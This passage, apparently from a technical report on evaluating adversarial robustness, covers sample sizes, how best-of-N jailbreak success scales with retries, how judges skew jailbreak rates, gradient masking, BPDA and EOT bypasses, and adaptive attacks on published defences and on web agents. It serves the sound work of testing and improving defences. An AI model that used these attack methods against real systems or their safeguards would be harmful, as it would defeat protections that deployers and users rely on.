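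Tests of language models are often far too small to detect such differences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task, and reports a margin of error of ±19 points. That margin is based on a conservative inequality, and the Wilson interval would give about ±13 points at a rate of 50%. Even so, the paper calculates that its tests could reliably detect only differences of about 28 points.

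Related inputs shrink the effective sample further. If inputs come in groups of *m* with correlation ρ within a group, the sample carries about as much information as $n/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent inputs. A thousand video frames in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1, are equivalent to about 526 independent images, and the interval around a 95% pass rate widens to roughly 92.8% to 96.6%.

### Attackers choose their inputs

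All these formulas describe the average over the population the team sampled. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking test inputs to real ones, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on failures in use. A model could fail on every photograph taken at night, and a test set of daytime photographs would not reveal it. A random sample of last year's traffic solves this problem for ordinary users, but not for attackers, who can send inputs that last year's users didn't.

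An attacker may not need unusual inputs. A pass rate of 95% over ten equally common classes could mean 95% in each, or 100% in nine and 50% in the tenth. In the second case, an attacker who knows about the tenth class and can use inputs from it succeeds half the time.

Measured gaps in robust accuracy between classes are large. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) reports an average robust accuracy of 51% on CIFAR-10, but only 23% for the worst class. *WAT* (2023) gives an average of 46% and a worst-class figure of 23% for a network trained with TRADES and attacked with 20-step PGD. Ordinary training also leaves gaps, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) finds that adversarial training widens them. The paper also warns that relying on the average is especially dangerous if the weak class is important, such as "human".

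Setting a minimum pass rate for each class helps catch weak classes, but it requires more data. With 100 images per class, 95 passes give a confidence interval of 88.8% to 97.8%. Even if all ten classes had a true pass rate of 95%, the lowest score would typically be about 92% by chance. A team should therefore retest a low-scoring class on new images before concluding that it is weak.

### Several tries

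An attacker usually needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^K .$$

If a model fails on 5% of inputs, an attacker who tries 20 randomly chosen source images has a 64% chance of at least one success, and one who tries 60 has a 95% chance. To keep that chance below 5% for an attacker who tries 100 images, the model would need a pass rate of about 99.95%. Demonstrating that rate would require testing about 5,840 inputs without a failure.

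Real attempts are rarely independent, and the error can go either way:

| What the attacker does | Compared with the formula, real success is |
|---|---|
| Sends unrelated images picked at random | About the same |
| Sends near-copies of one image | Lower |
| Resends one altered image to a model with no random component | Lower, because every try gives the same answer |
| Picks images from a weak class | Higher |
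| Tries candidates on a copy of the model and sends only those that work | Much higher |

The formula also fails when an attacker retries the same item and items differ in difficulty. Language models normally sample their answers at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose half of all forbidden requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is 5%, but after 60 tries per request the attacker has succeeded on only about 50% of requests, rather than the 95% the formula predicts.

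Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed both parts of this on real data. Each item followed the formula with its own *q*, but the average over items usually rose much more slowly because a few very hard items needed many tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this to forecast success rates. They assume the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large *K*, the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded is then roughly proportional to $K^{-\alpha}$. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which they use in a simulation, the average success rate per try is 9%. After 100 tries per request, the attack has succeeded on about 74% of requests, while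 the simple formula predicts more than 99.9%. Each tenfold increase in tries then cuts the remaining share by a factor of about 2.5.

From 100 tries per request, their method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The shape of the curve is still disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues for a log-normal distribution and finds no clean power law. Extrapolating well beyond the tested number of tries is therefore risky, though less so than reporting a single try and assuming the results of further tries. The ranking of attacks can also change with more tries. Feng and colleagues found one attack that was weaker than another on the first try but stronger by the fifteenth.

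### Models with a random component

Some image defences add random noise to each input, so an attacker can keep submitting the same altered image until the model mislabels it. If the model labels the image correctly with probability *p* each time, it labels it correctly all *N* times with probability $p^N$. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "nag factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023).

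A single run per image can't distinguish a model that fails at random from one that always fails on the same images. One model might have a 95% chance of getting each attacked image right on any run, while another always gets 95% of the images right and the rest wrong. Both score about 95% on one run. If the attacker may submit each image 60 times, the first model gets only about 5% of the images right on every try, while the second still gets 95%. A tester therefore has to run each altered image as many times as the threat model lets an attacker submit it, and count it as a pass only if the model is right every time.

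Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. When the attacker could resubmit, the random version was less robust than one that reused the same noise every time. But fixing the noise can also weaken a defence. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator, kept 88% accuracy against a version of Auto-PGD when it used fresh noise each time, but 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%.

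Training is also random, so an interval for one trained model's pass rate doesn't apply to the next model trained. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks' clean accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, a verification program could prove robustness for an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks. Certified robustness may vary more than pass rates under attack, but a team that retrains a model still has to repeat the test, even if the training procedure is unchanged.

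### Tuning against the suite

A team that fails a test usually changes the model and runs the same suite again. After enough rounds, the suite in effect serves as training data. If 20 versions all had a true pass rate of 94% and their mistakes were unrelated, there would be an 88% chance that at least one scored 95% or more on 1,000 inputs.

A measured pass rate becomes less reliable when each new version of a model depends on earlier scores. Suppose a program answers 1,000 two-label questions at random, 100 times. It keeps each list of answers that scores above 50%, reverses each one that scores below, and takes a majority vote. The vote scores about 60% on those questions and 50% on new ones, although the program has learned nothing about the task. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) states that the usual error for *k* evaluations chosen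 in advance grows with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, where *n* is the number of test questions. When each choice depends on earlier results, the guarantee is exponentially worse in *k*, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that it no longer usefully limits the error once *k* reaches *n*.

In practice, reusing a test set has inflated scores much less than theory allows. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to compare tuning on the test set with tuning on separate data. Using the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than the variation between training runs, and model rankings barely changed. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons, it gained nothing. One reason, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models tend to make the same mistakes,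 so 20 versions don't give 20 separate chances of a lucky score.

These studies are only partly reassuring for a release threshold because they measured clean accuracy. Tuning can raise a pass rate by making the attack work badly instead of making the model more robust, and clean accuracy has no equivalent problem. Stable rankings don't help much either, because accuracy can still fall. When researchers built new test sets, the rankings held but accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of that to small differences in the new images, not to overfitting, but either cause could put a model below its threshold on new images.

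Keeping the test set secret helps prevent developers from training on it directly. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data withheld from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers can still tune to the scores they get back, as *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm that allows many rounds of feedback while provably avoiding overfitting. For most teams, it is simpler to tune on one suite and keep a second sample for a single test just before release.

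### Comparing attack success rates between studies

Large samples don't make two studies comparable if the studies define success differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreaks, methods that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The first jailbreak counted as a success if any of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the second got only one answer per request. A method that works on 1% of tries would score 98% under the first rule.

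A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and how they decide can greatly change the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one model, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed just translated the request back into English.

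The choice of judge can even change which of two models appears more vulnerable. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older model as more vulnerable, another the newer one, and a human annotator found little difference.

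Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If the true success rate is *a*, and the judge flags a share *t* of real successes and a share *f* of harmless answers, the measured rate is on average

$$t\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

Suppose the true attack success rate *a* is 1%, and the judge flags 90% of successful attacks (*t*) and 5% of failed ones (*f*). The measured rate is then about 5.9%, most of it false alarms. A judge can also make one system look worse than another even if it is equally accurate overall on both. In one example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. A tester who knows *t* and *f* for each system can calculate *a* from the measured rate. Differences in the number of tries are harder to correct for afterwards, because that takes a log of every attempt.

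## How can a model pass FGSM and PGD tests and still be easy to fool?

Testing more images narrows the margin of error around a pass rate, but it doesn't make the attack better at finding adversarial examples. FGSM and PGD rely on the gradient of the loss. If that gradient is zero, random or wrong, a condition called gradient masking, the attacks can miss adversarial examples well within the budget, and the model passes. An attack can also fail with accurate gradients if the objective it optimizes doesn't lead to misclassification.

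### Overfitting to a one-step attack

Adversarial training with FGSM needs much less computation than training with PGD, but it can produce a model that resists only FGSM. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large perturbation budgets did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that the two attacks find similar examples, so training with FGSM is reasonable.

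Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure "catastrophic overfitting" and measured it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They tested each model with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts.

| FGSM examples used in training | Clean accuracy | Pass rate under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the original image, step of ε | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
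| Random start, step of ε | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The two models that fail completely are about as accurate on clean images as the others, so clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

Wong and colleagues think the cause is the narrow range of examples in training. FGSM from the original image changes almost every value by exactly ε, up or down, so training leaves out the smaller changes in between. A step of 2ε from a random start has the same effect, because it always reaches or passes the limit, and clipping then sets the change to exactly ε. The model in the earlier one-dimensional example was likewise right on the clean input and at the point where FGSM lands, but wrong in between.

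FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, so a network may also learn to infer the label from that change and ignore the picture itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model return a particular label. They report that collapsed models have triggers that work across images and differ between classes.

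A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training collapsed after about 30 epochs and the random-start version after about 180. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same failure with a one-step attack other than FGSM. It also found that when the model collapsed, accuracy under FGSM jumped on test images as well as training images. A release test that uses FGSM therefore won't reveal the collapse, even on new images.

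The collapse can be very fast. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart during such a collapse, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

A weak version of PGD also misses the collapse. With three steps of 2/255, which add up to less than the budget of 8/255, measured accuracy rose to 86% as the model lost its robustness. Ten steps weren't always enough either. One collapsed model scored 74.0% under FGSM and 43.2% under ten-step PGD on validation images, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. A team with a 40% threshold would have released it based on either the FGSM or the PGD result.

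The paper's remedy is to keep a running average of the model's weights and revert to it whenever accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with this safeguard collapsed, compared with two of four without it. According to the paper, no collapses in four runs is still consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

One-step training can produce real robustness, but it is a mistake to test a model with the same weak attack used to train it. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks, one with random-start FGSM and one with PGD. They used a verification program to find each network's exact robustness at ε = 0.1, which was 96.8% for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network.

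### Outputs that are too large

PGD can also fail because a model is extremely confident, like the CIFAR-10 model whose scores Croce and Hein had to divide by a constant. The formula for the cross-entropy gradient shows why. With $z_i$ for the raw score of label *i* and $p_i$ for its probability,

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

As the model becomes more confident in the correct label *y*, $1-p_y$ and every $p_i$ in the sum approach zero. Computers can round the resulting tiny gradient to exactly zero, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no direction in which to change the input. Without rounding, a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one, because both attacks use only its sign.

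Suppose a model has two labels and the correct one's score is higher by *G*, so the wrong label's probability is roughly $e^{-G}$. In standard single precision, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once *G* exceeds about 17. The first term then disappears, and the gradient no longer directs the attack to lower the correct label's score. Once *G* exceeds about 100, the wrong label's probability also rounds to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and the attack doesn't move. In half precision, which some teams use to save memory, the two limits are about 8 and 17.

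In that CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry in the gradient was zero before the division. An MNIST model from the same research had the same weakness. It scored 99.10% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 90.85% under AutoAttack.

Testers can also use division to check an attack. Dividing every score by the same positive number can't change the model's true pass rate, so if the measured rate falls, the original attack missed inputs that fool the model.

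A single divisor may suit some images and not others. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier loss, MIFPE, that divides each image's scores by the gap between its two highest scores, so the gap always becomes 1. With two labels, the leading one then gets a probability of 0.73 however confident the model was, which leaves a useful gradient. The paper reports that 100 iterations with this loss gave results comparable to AutoAttack's 4,900 iterations.

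### Broken, random and vanishing gradients

Some defences ruin the gradient by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of these "obfuscated gradients" and a way around each.

A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect, often because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, so 0.43 becomes 0.4. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't affect the output, so the exact gradient is zero. The attacker can run the model as usual, including the rounding, and then compute the gradient as if the rounding step had left its input unchanged. If that gradient points towards a brighter pixel, three PGD steps of 0.01 raise the pixel to 0.46. The defence then rounds it to 0.5 instead of 0.4, which changes the input to the rest of the model.

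Athalye and colleagues named this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works for any component that the attacker can replace with a similar smooth function. The attacker should use the replacement only to calculate gradients. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the model's output, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because its gradients are approximate.

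Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time the model runs, such as resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random choice can be wrong for the next. The attacker's answer is to average the gradient over many random choices, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(t_j(x),y),$$

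where each $t_j$ is one random version of the transformation. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is +1 and the random choices add noise with a standard deviation of 3. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single gradient has the wrong sign 37% of the time. Averaging 10 gradients reduces this to about 15%, and averaging 100 to about 0.04%.

When Croce and Hein tested random defences in 2020, they averaged 20 gradients per attack step. One defence, ME-Net, rebuilds each image from a random subset of its pixels. The version without adversarial training had a published accuracy under attack of 40.8%, but Croce and Hein measured 18.2%.

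Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run a long loop of calculations before classifying an image. A typical one "purifies" the image by repeatedly adjusting it to look more like normal data. The gradient has to pass back through every round of the loop, so it can shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. The attacker can avoid the loop by writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the purifier would leave unchanged, and following the gradient with respect to $z$.

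Attackers often need to combine these methods. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses both BPDA and EOT to test a system that looks for defects in photographs of products. It scores the system by the chance that it ranks a random defective item above a random normal one, so guessing scores 50%. On one dataset, the system scored 97.7% on clean images, 78.2% under FGSM, 76.2% under 20-step PGD and 67.1% under the combined attack. On another dataset, plain PGD was slightly stronger than the combined attack, so a tester should run both and report the lower score.

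The test code can also be at fault. *Auto-ART* cites research that found the usual software computed incorrect gradients through defences that purify images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator).

### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues tried their new attacks on defenses from nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed robustness against white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks completely defeated six of those and partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN.

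| Defence | How it works | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
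| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards what a generative model considers likely | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another model's adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

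The CIFAR-10 rows used an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), except for cascade adversarial training, which used 0.015. Local intrinsic dimensionality's developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had intended it only for studying and detecting adversarial examples, not as a defence.

Several published figures had been much higher. PixelDefend's was 46%, and the strongest input transformations kept more than 60%. Random resizing had scored 32.8% under its developers' strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of random patterns. The developers had dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the whole range of patterns and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times it was tested.

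A defence can even make a model easier to fool. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a published accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under BPDA, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the model against a weaker attack, so it hadn't learned to resist BPDA.

Defense-GAN resisted attack partly because it works imperfectly. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that its generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave those images unchanged, so its accuracy would be 0%. The real version alters them slightly, which often makes the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then switched to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

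The two defences whose figures held up both used adversarial training. The claimed figure for cascade adversarial training was only 16%, because its developers had already run a strong attack on it. The study showed that most of these defences had passed iterative gradient attacks for reasons unrelated to robustness. It is now eight years old, and its main methods have become standard tools.

### Five warning signs

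Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that suggest a gradient attack isn't working:

1. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack is probably stuck.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker has more information.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
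5. A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The third sign is the easiest to check. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image plain grey, so the pass rate on a test set with ten equally common labels should be at most 10%. If it's higher, the attack is failing to find changes that would fool the model.

A team may find a warning sign in results it already has. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second sign in its developers' own evaluation, where it scored 80% under a white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack, which is computed on a different model. The signs can also come from a poorly configured attack, which also makes the score unreliable. In the earlier tests on network traffic, PGD was weaker than FGSM because its steps were too short to reach the limit.

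*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tests for the second sign in a family of models that compare each input with stored examples. It uses SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. SPSA beat PGD on only one model, and the paper concludes that the others have no gradient masking. This is fairly weak evidence because, for most models, SPSA used 16 samples to estimate a gradient over 784 pixels, and it may have lost to PGD just because those estimates were noisy.

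Finding no warning signs doesn't clear a model. Athalye and colleagues said that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network, in amounts that the network learns during training. It shows none of the five signs. They trained an image classifier with and without it on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training at ε = 4/255:

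| Attack | Without noise | With noise | With noise, gradients averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.72% | 71.24% | 60.64% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add almost 10 points of accuracy. When the attack averages 25 gradients per step, the noisy model is more than 6 points less accurate than the one without noise. Averaging wouldn't change the result for the model without noise, since its gradient is the same every time. In all 16 tested combinations of network, budget and type of noise, the noise raised accuracy under ordinary PGD and lowered it below the baseline once the attack averaged its gradients.

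The checklist probably missed this because it compares attacks with one another. The noise weakened FGSM and PGD by similar amounts, so PGD still looked stronger than FGSM, as expected. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, but warn that this may still miss some cases.

Researchers still rely on such checks. Gonçalves and colleagues found that accuracy with their add-on fell as PGD took more steps and as the attack grew stronger, and they present this as evidence against obfuscated gradients. But about two-thirds of the add-on's gain under 100-step PGD disappeared under AutoAttack, even though the add-on had passed the checks.

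*Auto-ART* says the understanding of gradient masking is "still evolving". It cites research that attributes the inflated scores of some TRADES models to masking caused by particular training settings. It also concludes that no single procedure covers all of ordinary models, randomized models, models that combine images with text, and AI agents.

### Dummy classes

AutoAttack catches many of these failures because it uses several losses and includes an attack that needs no gradients. But all of its attacks rely on the assumption that the model fails once any other label scores higher than the correct one, and this is false for a recent type of defence.

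The defence doubles the number of model outputs. For CIFAR-10, it adds a "dummy" label for each of the ten real labels. The model learns to label a clean image of a cat "cat" and an attacked one "dummy cat". When the model is in use, the software translates "dummy cat" back to "cat", so both answers count as correct.

Suppose the scores for an image of a cat are 4 for "cat", 1 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". A standard attack tries to push any other score above that of "cat", and training has made "dummy cat" the easiest to raise. The attack might end with scores of 2, 5 and 2. "Dummy cat" is now 3 points above "cat", which meets the attack's goal, but the final answer is still "cat" because a "dummy cat" prediction counts as "cat". To cause a real error, the attack has to raise "dog" above both.

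Yu and colleagues built an attack with that goal. Write $z_y$ for the score of the correct label and $z_{y'}$ for the score of its dummy. Their loss combines two cross-entropy terms,

$$\alpha\, L(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(x,y'), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y'})}},$$

where *c* controls how sharply the weight shifts between the two labels. Raising this loss lowers the scores of both, with more effort on whichever is higher. Both terms also use the MIFPE rescaling. The table compares this attack, DAWA, with standard ones on models that add dummy classes to three kinds of adversarial training, all at ε = 8/255.

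| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 88.81% | 62.71% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.65% | 57.81% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 89.51% | 63.80% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 70.71% | 29.56% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 56.73% | 34.32% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
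| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 72.29% | 30.73% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

All three CIFAR-10 models meet a 50% threshold under AutoAttack, but all fall below 40% under DAWA. For comparison, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports 44.33% under AutoAttack for ordinary PGD training on the same type of network. The training recipes differ, so the comparison is rough, but dummy classes seem to have made the PGD-trained model easier to fool.

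On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, DAWA lowered accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900, so more computation wouldn't have fixed the AutoAttack result.

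## What happens when the attack is designed against the model under test?

DAWA is an adaptive attack because Yu and colleagues wrote its loss to target the dummy-class defence. Experts used to build every attack of this kind by hand, but search programs and AI agents now do part of the work.

### The procedure

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked 13 published defences and described how they found each attack as well as the result. They followed roughly the same steps each time:

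1. Read the paper and the source code, and work out how the defence arrives at its final answer.
2. Guess what the original test missed. It may have used too few steps, for example, or ignored the part of the defence that does most of the work.
3. Choose a loss that is high only when the attack is close to succeeding.
4. Choose an algorithm to maximise that loss, and run it.
5. Study the failures, form a new guess and repeat.

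They found that a defence's code was often a better guide than the theory behind it. One of the 13 defences combined three networks, four scoring terms and a lot of randomness, so they planned their attack around what the program computed and largely ignored the probability theory that motivated the defence.

"Adaptive" also has a looser meaning. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, separates "defense-adaptive" attacks, which use knowledge of the defence, from "iterative-adaptive" attacks, which adjust each attempt to the target's earlier responses. An attacker can use an iterative-adaptive attack without knowing that a defence exists.

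### Thirteen defences, thirteen weaker results

Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), with at most one for each underlying idea. Few defence papers included an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The 13 defences therefore came from a field that had largely adopted the better testing researchers had been asking for.

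All 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked were substantially weaker than their developers had claimed, and most gave no more protection than a baseline model. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers, and all but one group replied. Every group that replied accepted that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences before they knew the results, but they didn't choose them at random, so the results don't give a failure rate for defences in general.

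The new attacks needed no new techniques. For their supposedly adaptive tests, many developers had taken an attack that beat an earlier defence and run it on their own defence without tailoring it.

### One case in full: k-winners-take-all

K-winners-take-all was designed to ruin the gradient by keeping only the strongest signals in each layer. Its claimed accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 13.1% for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

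Tramèr and colleagues found several problems in the original test. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Some minimised the L2 size of the change, although the developers measured accuracy under an L-infinity budget. Those attacks should have looked much weaker than the others, but their scores were often within a few points of the others' scores. The developers had also run a transfer attack from a separately trained copy of the network and called it the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally.

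They started with plain PGD and raised the steps to 400. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. When they plotted the model's scores along a random direction, the scores stayed almost flat, jumped, and stayed flat again, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient was accurate on each flat stretch but gave no information about the jumps.

An invented example shows why this defeats PGD. Suppose that as one input value rises, the loss falls by 0.2 over every interval of 0.01 and then jumps up by 0.5. The gradient is −20 almost everywhere, so PGD lowers the value, even though each rise of 0.01 adds 0.3 to the loss overall. An attacker who compares the loss at two points 0.05 apart measures a rise of 1.5 and correctly raises the value.

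The final attack did this for all the pixels together, estimating the overall slope at each step from 20,000 copies of the image with random noise about as large as the budget. After 100 steps, the ordinary network's accuracy was 0% and the adversarially trained network's was 0.16%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps about 44% under AutoAttack at the same budget, so the defence had removed the protection that adversarial training normally gives.

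### A loss that tracks success

Another of the 13 defences tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise. For each input, it measures how far the predicted label's score is ahead of another label's score, then measures the same lead again with random noise added. If *a* is the predicted label, *i* another label and η the noise, the test statistic is

$$T_i(x) = \big[z_a(x)-z_i(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_a(x+\eta)-z_i(x+\eta)\big].$$

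If noise reduces the lead by more than a set limit, the defence rejects the input. Standard attacks fail this test for two different reasons, as these invented figures show for a limit of 2:

| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Fall | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | No |
| PGD example | 20 | 12 | 8 | Yes |
| Smallest successful change | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | Yes |
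| Adaptive example | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | No |

PGD pushes the wrong label's score as high as possible, which gives it an unnaturally large lead over the other labels. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops at the decision boundary, where a little noise restores the right answer. The developers had tried averaging PGD's gradients over the noise, but they kept PGD's usual loss, so the leads were still too large. They reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

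Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's scores, by minimising

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected it 17% of the time with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. Averaging the new loss over random noise lowered the detection rate to 0%, below the defence's false-alarm rate on ordinary images.

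A loss is "consistent" if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if it finds the highest possible loss. This happens when the standard losses are used against models with dummy classes.

### Why simpler attacks did better

The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues kept as close as they could to plain gradient search on one well-chosen loss, and added complications only when that failed. A simple attack is easier to debug, because an attacker who combines five loss terms can't easily tell which one is making the attack fail.

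A complicated defence often depends on one or two parts. One of the 13 defences passed its outputs through log(exp(*y*)), which returns *y* in exact arithmetic but makes the gradients unstable on a computer. The attackers deleted that step and the defence failed. On the defence with three networks, a crude attack that tried random changes a few thousand times took MNIST accuracy below 50%. It worked because the model's estimates of its scores varied so much from run to run.

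They also advise attacking the whole defence, including any image preprocessing, if gradients can pass through it. If a white-box attack stalls, the tester should try a black-box attack on the same loss. Developers who combine a new defence with adversarial training also need to use a strong adaptive attack during training, since several of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

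The gap between ordinary and adaptive tests was still there in November 2026. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that look at web shop pages to operate the shops. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. The test used only 60 pages, but the 95% intervals (28.3–51.7% and 1.7–16.7%) don't overlap.

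### Can a program design the attack?

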